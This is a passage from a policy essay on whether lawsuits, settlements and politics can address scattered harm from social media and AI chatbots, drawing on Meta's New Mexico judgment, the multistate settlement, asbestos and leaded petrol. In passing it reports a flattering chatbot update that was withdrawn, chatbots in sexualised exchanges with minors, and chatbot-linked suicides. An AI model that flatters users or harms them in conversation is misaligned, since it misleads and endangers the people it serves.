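In an ordinary injury lawsuit, the court considers one person's injury and usually awards money if the defendant helped cause it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a claim by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm, according to Fortune (2026). They awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed.

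Thousands of verdicts like this one could be expensive, but each covers only the harm to the people who sued. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion. About 142,000 plaintiffs would have to win $6 million each to match that, though far fewer could still cause the company serious trouble.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Judges generally tailor injunctions to the conduct that caused the harm. A developer that loses a case about its chatbot's answers can therefore expect an order about those answers, not about training its next model.

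Public nuisance law avoids part of this difficulty. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to reasonably clean air, and a state can sue on behalf of the whole community. New Mexico brought such a claim against Meta, and the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) is probably the best available guide to what these claims can do about diffuse harm.

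The state's expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A share that low would probably not be enough for any one child's family to win a case, but the state won its case.

It won with evidence that many statisticians would question. Ward analysed a 2023 survey of students and adjusted for the other influences it recorded. Students who used social media more than once an hour were 25% more likely to have attempted suicide than those who used it less, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Judge Bryan Biedscheid instead considered the evidence as a whole, including testimony from clinicians and teachers. He added that even without the percentages, anxiety,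 depression and lost sleep were a "highly probable result" of Meta's design. Courts may therefore be willing to act on aggregate harm well before it would meet a statistical trigger.

Meta also argued that other companies and other causes had contributed. The judge held that a defendant is liable if it is a substantial factor in the nuisance, then reduced the payment to reflect Meta's market share. Market share is one way to divide a total among several companies when nobody can trace each injury to its source.

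#### The factory stays open

The New Mexico court was much more cautious about remedies. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge adopted the comparison and wrote that his decision "does not seek to close or demolish Meta's platforms". He ordered Meta to:

- pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment, on top of $375 million in penalties that a jury had set earlier;
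- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram;
- stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours;
- prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them.

He refused to order changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that they contributed to addictive use. Such orders might violate free-speech law and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Meta was also the only company in court, and he was concerned that restricting it alone could damage it while its rivals kept the same features. He thought heavy age checks would send users to other platforms. He left industry-wide rules to legislatures and the executive.

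The same reasoning would make it very hard to obtain a halt. In the judge's comparison, a halt would forbid the owner to build the next factory while other owners kept building. The existing factory would stay open, since current chatbots would keep running. New Mexico law allows an injunction against future harm only if the harm is highly probable, not if it is "doubtful, eventual, or contingent". Harm from a chatbot in daily use can meet that test much more easily than harm from a model that doesn't exist yet.

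PBS reports that the order also applies only to children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing the new features, and that the company plans to appeal. Nuisance claims over products have failed on appeal before. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law didn't cover making and selling prescription opioids.

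#### What Meta agreed to

A settlement can go further than a court order because the defendant consents. The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* had described it as a potential trillion-dollar case. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and with Texas for over $1 billion more, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the main settlement needed a federal judge's approval.

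Under the settlement with Meta, teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which a parent can lift. They can also choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That option changes how Meta presents content, a change the New Mexico judge had been unwilling to order. Most obligations last ten years. An independent auditor checks compliance, but its recommendations don't bind Meta.

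The settlement also addresses the problem of acting against one company at a time. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, about $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta's limits tighten to one hour a day and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The condition can lapse if a new app without such limits becomes popular, defined as at least 5 million teenagers using it for half an hour a day over four months.

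AI developers could agree to a pause in much the same way, each promising to stop for as long as its main rivals did. But Meta gave up some of its teenage users' time, whereas a halt would require a developer to give up its next product. Forcing that would probably take a far greater legal threat, and competition law might make an agreement between rivals risky unless a government was involved.

Asbestos litigation shows that courts can stop an industry without an injunction, if enough separate verdicts make the business unprofitable, though in that case it took a generation. Workers sued manufacturers one at a time. By the time Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it faced about 16,500 suits. Dozens of other companies followed, and American use of asbestos collapsed decades before the government banned the last type still in use. The claims succeeded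 partly because asbestos causes recognisable diseases. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, rarely has another cause, while suicide has many.

### Who notices scattered harm

Political explanations start from the idea that the size of a harm is a poor predictor of the attention it gets. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, harm or threaten a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. He expected such events to push a problem up the government's agenda, especially if organised groups already had proposals ready.

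The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 closely fits the prediction that new policy will follow a disaster. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Hurricanes led to less debate about new policy, partly because few groups were pressing for it. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that governments often learned little from disasters that had received plenty of attention. His work therefore gives stronger support to the prediction that disasters attract attention than to the prediction that new policy follows.

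For AI, the theory predicts that developers and governments will respond more strongly to one incident with a specific date than to a larger number of scattered injuries. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face is an example, but the explanation based on fit also predicts it. A better test would be a sudden disaster caused by a chatbot already on sale. Attention would explain the response better if developers stopped training, and fit would explain it better if they only withdrew the chatbot.

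In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily. The average loss in the FBI's 2025 internet crime complaints was about $21,000. A victim who spent $2,000 campaigning for stricter rules on AI wouldn't recover that loss, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. A developer with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to pay lobbyists.

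Olson's theory predicts that fraud victims will be poorly organised, and that AI companies and perhaps bereaved families will be well organised. This seems broadly right. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 after companies objected, while families who had lost a child found lawyers and testified. But experiments support the theory less well. When researchers give people money and let them contribute to a shared fund, many start by contributing around half, although keeping it all would pay better. Contributions usually fall as the game is repeated, but larger groups don't always do worse than small ones.

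Politicians can also act for people who haven't organised themselves. State attorneys general are mostly elected, and a popular lawsuit costs voters nothing. Attorneys general from both parties joined in Meta's settlement for the benefit of millions of teenagers who had never formed a lobby.

Thomas Schelling described a related bias in the 1960s. People may give more to save one identified person than to save many people known only as statistics. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let participants donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

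Later research has found little or no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average correlation at 0.05, and a large replication of the 2007 experiment found no effect. Charitable donations are also a poor proxy for decisions about regulation.

The AI cases are at least consistent with the bias. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the parents of Adam Raine sued, and much of what companies have changed since protects teenagers. Yet in the early group of cases that a California court coordinated, three of the five people who died were adults. Named victims may influence not only whether a company acts but whom it protects. (Companies also have legal and ethical reasons to put children first.)

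In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon defines slow violence as harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning from buried waste, and that many people don't recognise as violence. It produces few dramatic images, and its victims are often poor and far from power. Nixon's evidence comes mainly from literature and history, so his book is more useful for explaining why a harm is hard to portray than for predicting what governments will do. The concept fits chatbot harm only partly, because transcripts of teenagers' last conversations can be as dramatic as photographs, and newspapers have printed many of them. It better describes small losses to fraud, or users gradually losing touch with friends.

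The removal of lead from petrol counts against all these political explanations. No single disaster led to it. The damage was spread over millions of children, nobody could say how much any one child had been harmed, and oil companies and lead producers were well organised. Yet in 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year, after calculating that the benefits would far exceed the costs. It had good evidence from a national health survey, which found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

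Meta's settlement is another. The states obtained it without a focusing event, over years of gradual harm to largely anonymous teenagers. Scattered harm is probably harder to act on than a disaster, but politics alone doesn't make action impossible.

### Nobody has both the data and the power

The EPA had two things in 1985 that nobody has for AI. One was a national measurement of the harm, and the other was legal authority over the whole industry that caused it. For AI, different bodies have different pieces:

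| Body | What it can learn about total harm | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What users say to their models, but rarely what happens to them afterwards | Their own training and releases |
| Public health agencies | Deaths and hospital treatment, but not chatbot use | No AI development |
| FBI | Reported fraud and hacking losses, but not which model criminals used | Individual crimes |
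| State attorneys general | Company records, through subpoenas | Unlawful practices, if a court agrees |
| US Commerce Department | Unclear, since the administration discloses little | Access to particular models, through export controls |
| European Commission | Information that it requests from developers | A model's availability in the EU |

Because the work is divided this way, each body can do its job properly without anyone considering a halt. A health agency that noticed a rise in suicides couldn't tell whether chatbots had contributed, and a developer that saw more users in crisis wouldn't know how many had died. Even if they combined their records and found a serious problem, they would have no procedure for deciding whether the whole industry should stop.

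Lack of expert support doesn't seem to be the reason. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. One was to halt development or deployment immediately if a model crossed limits set by a third party. Between 51% and 78% agreed this would be effective, depending on the type of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible. Reporting incidents had more support, at 70% to 91%.

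The survey is two years old, and only 8% of the respondents worked in industry. It asked about disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination, but not self-harm or fraud. It also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, so they were judging how well a halt trigger would work under an institution that does not exist.

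OpenAI is the clearest case against this explanation. It can stop its own training at any time, and it has better data on distressed ChatGPT users than anyone else. Yet it is not known to have stopped training in response to suicides, or to have asked health agencies to help it count deaths among its users. A company that halts bears the losses itself, while much of the benefit goes to other people, so having the data and the power to stop may not be enough without a reason to use them.

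The Commerce Department is a different sort of exception, because it used export laws to make Anthropic withdraw two models when the government became worried enough, even though no agency existed to license AI models. Officials might also find a way to stop training if they thought the matter urgent. The institutional gap may therefore result partly from weak political demand. The gap matters most for harm that never looks urgent on any particular day.

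Poor fit best explains why self-harm has not stopped training, and the law explains why the remedies are so often money and product changes. The lack of an institution matters more for the total harm, because nobody is responsible for noticing if many tolerable harms add up to an intolerable total. The political theories help explain how quickly people respond, but their predictions are the least reliable.

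### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that the system works. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update within days, governments blocked Grok until its owner promised safeguards, and developers paused training when failures occurred during it. Each remedy roughly matched its problem, and people who didn't cause the harm kept the products they found useful. Courts are also learning. Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School calls Meta's settlement "paradigm-shifting" in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026). Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers should take it as a warning that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children.

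The other reading is that each remedy deals with one feature, one company or one group of users, and no one is responsible for the harm that remains. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that the settlement leaves in place Meta's business model of holding young people's attention. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the harm "an industry-wide problem" in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), but TikTok and YouTube had not accepted the same limits when Meta settled.

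Investors didn't seem alarmed. Meta's shares fell by half a percent after the New Mexico order (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*) and rose 2.3% after the settlement, according to Techopedia, citing Reuters. This is only weak evidence that the penalties were too small, because investors may have expected worse or welcomed the end of a long dispute.

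Measuring harm before and after each remedy would give better evidence. The first reading would gain support if injuries per user fell after a product change, stayed low in the next model, and didn't rise on rival products. The second would gain support if every company complied with its own settlement while total injuries kept growing, or if a failure that one developer had fixed kept recurring in other developers' products. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, similarly told Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience, because Meta's own account isn't enough.

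Meta's settlement could provide an early test. Forty-seven states signed it, Florida and New Mexico did not, and Texas has its own agreement. If Meta doesn't extend the new limits to Florida, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama, before and after the limits begin. They would also need to count time on TikTok and YouTube, because a fall in harm on Instagram would mean little if teenagers had taken the same habits to another app.

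Fraud is a harder test for the view that the system works, because victims usually can't identify either the criminal or the model. A government can still make someone pay for the total losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the victim's bank and the criminal's bank each paying half. This gives banks a reason to prevent fraud whether or not it involves AI. If such measures reduce losses even as AI improves, a halt would be unnecessary to control fraud. It would be much harder to argue that a proportionate remedy exists if losses keep rising after banks and phone companies have taken the obvious precautions, and rise fastest after better models are released.
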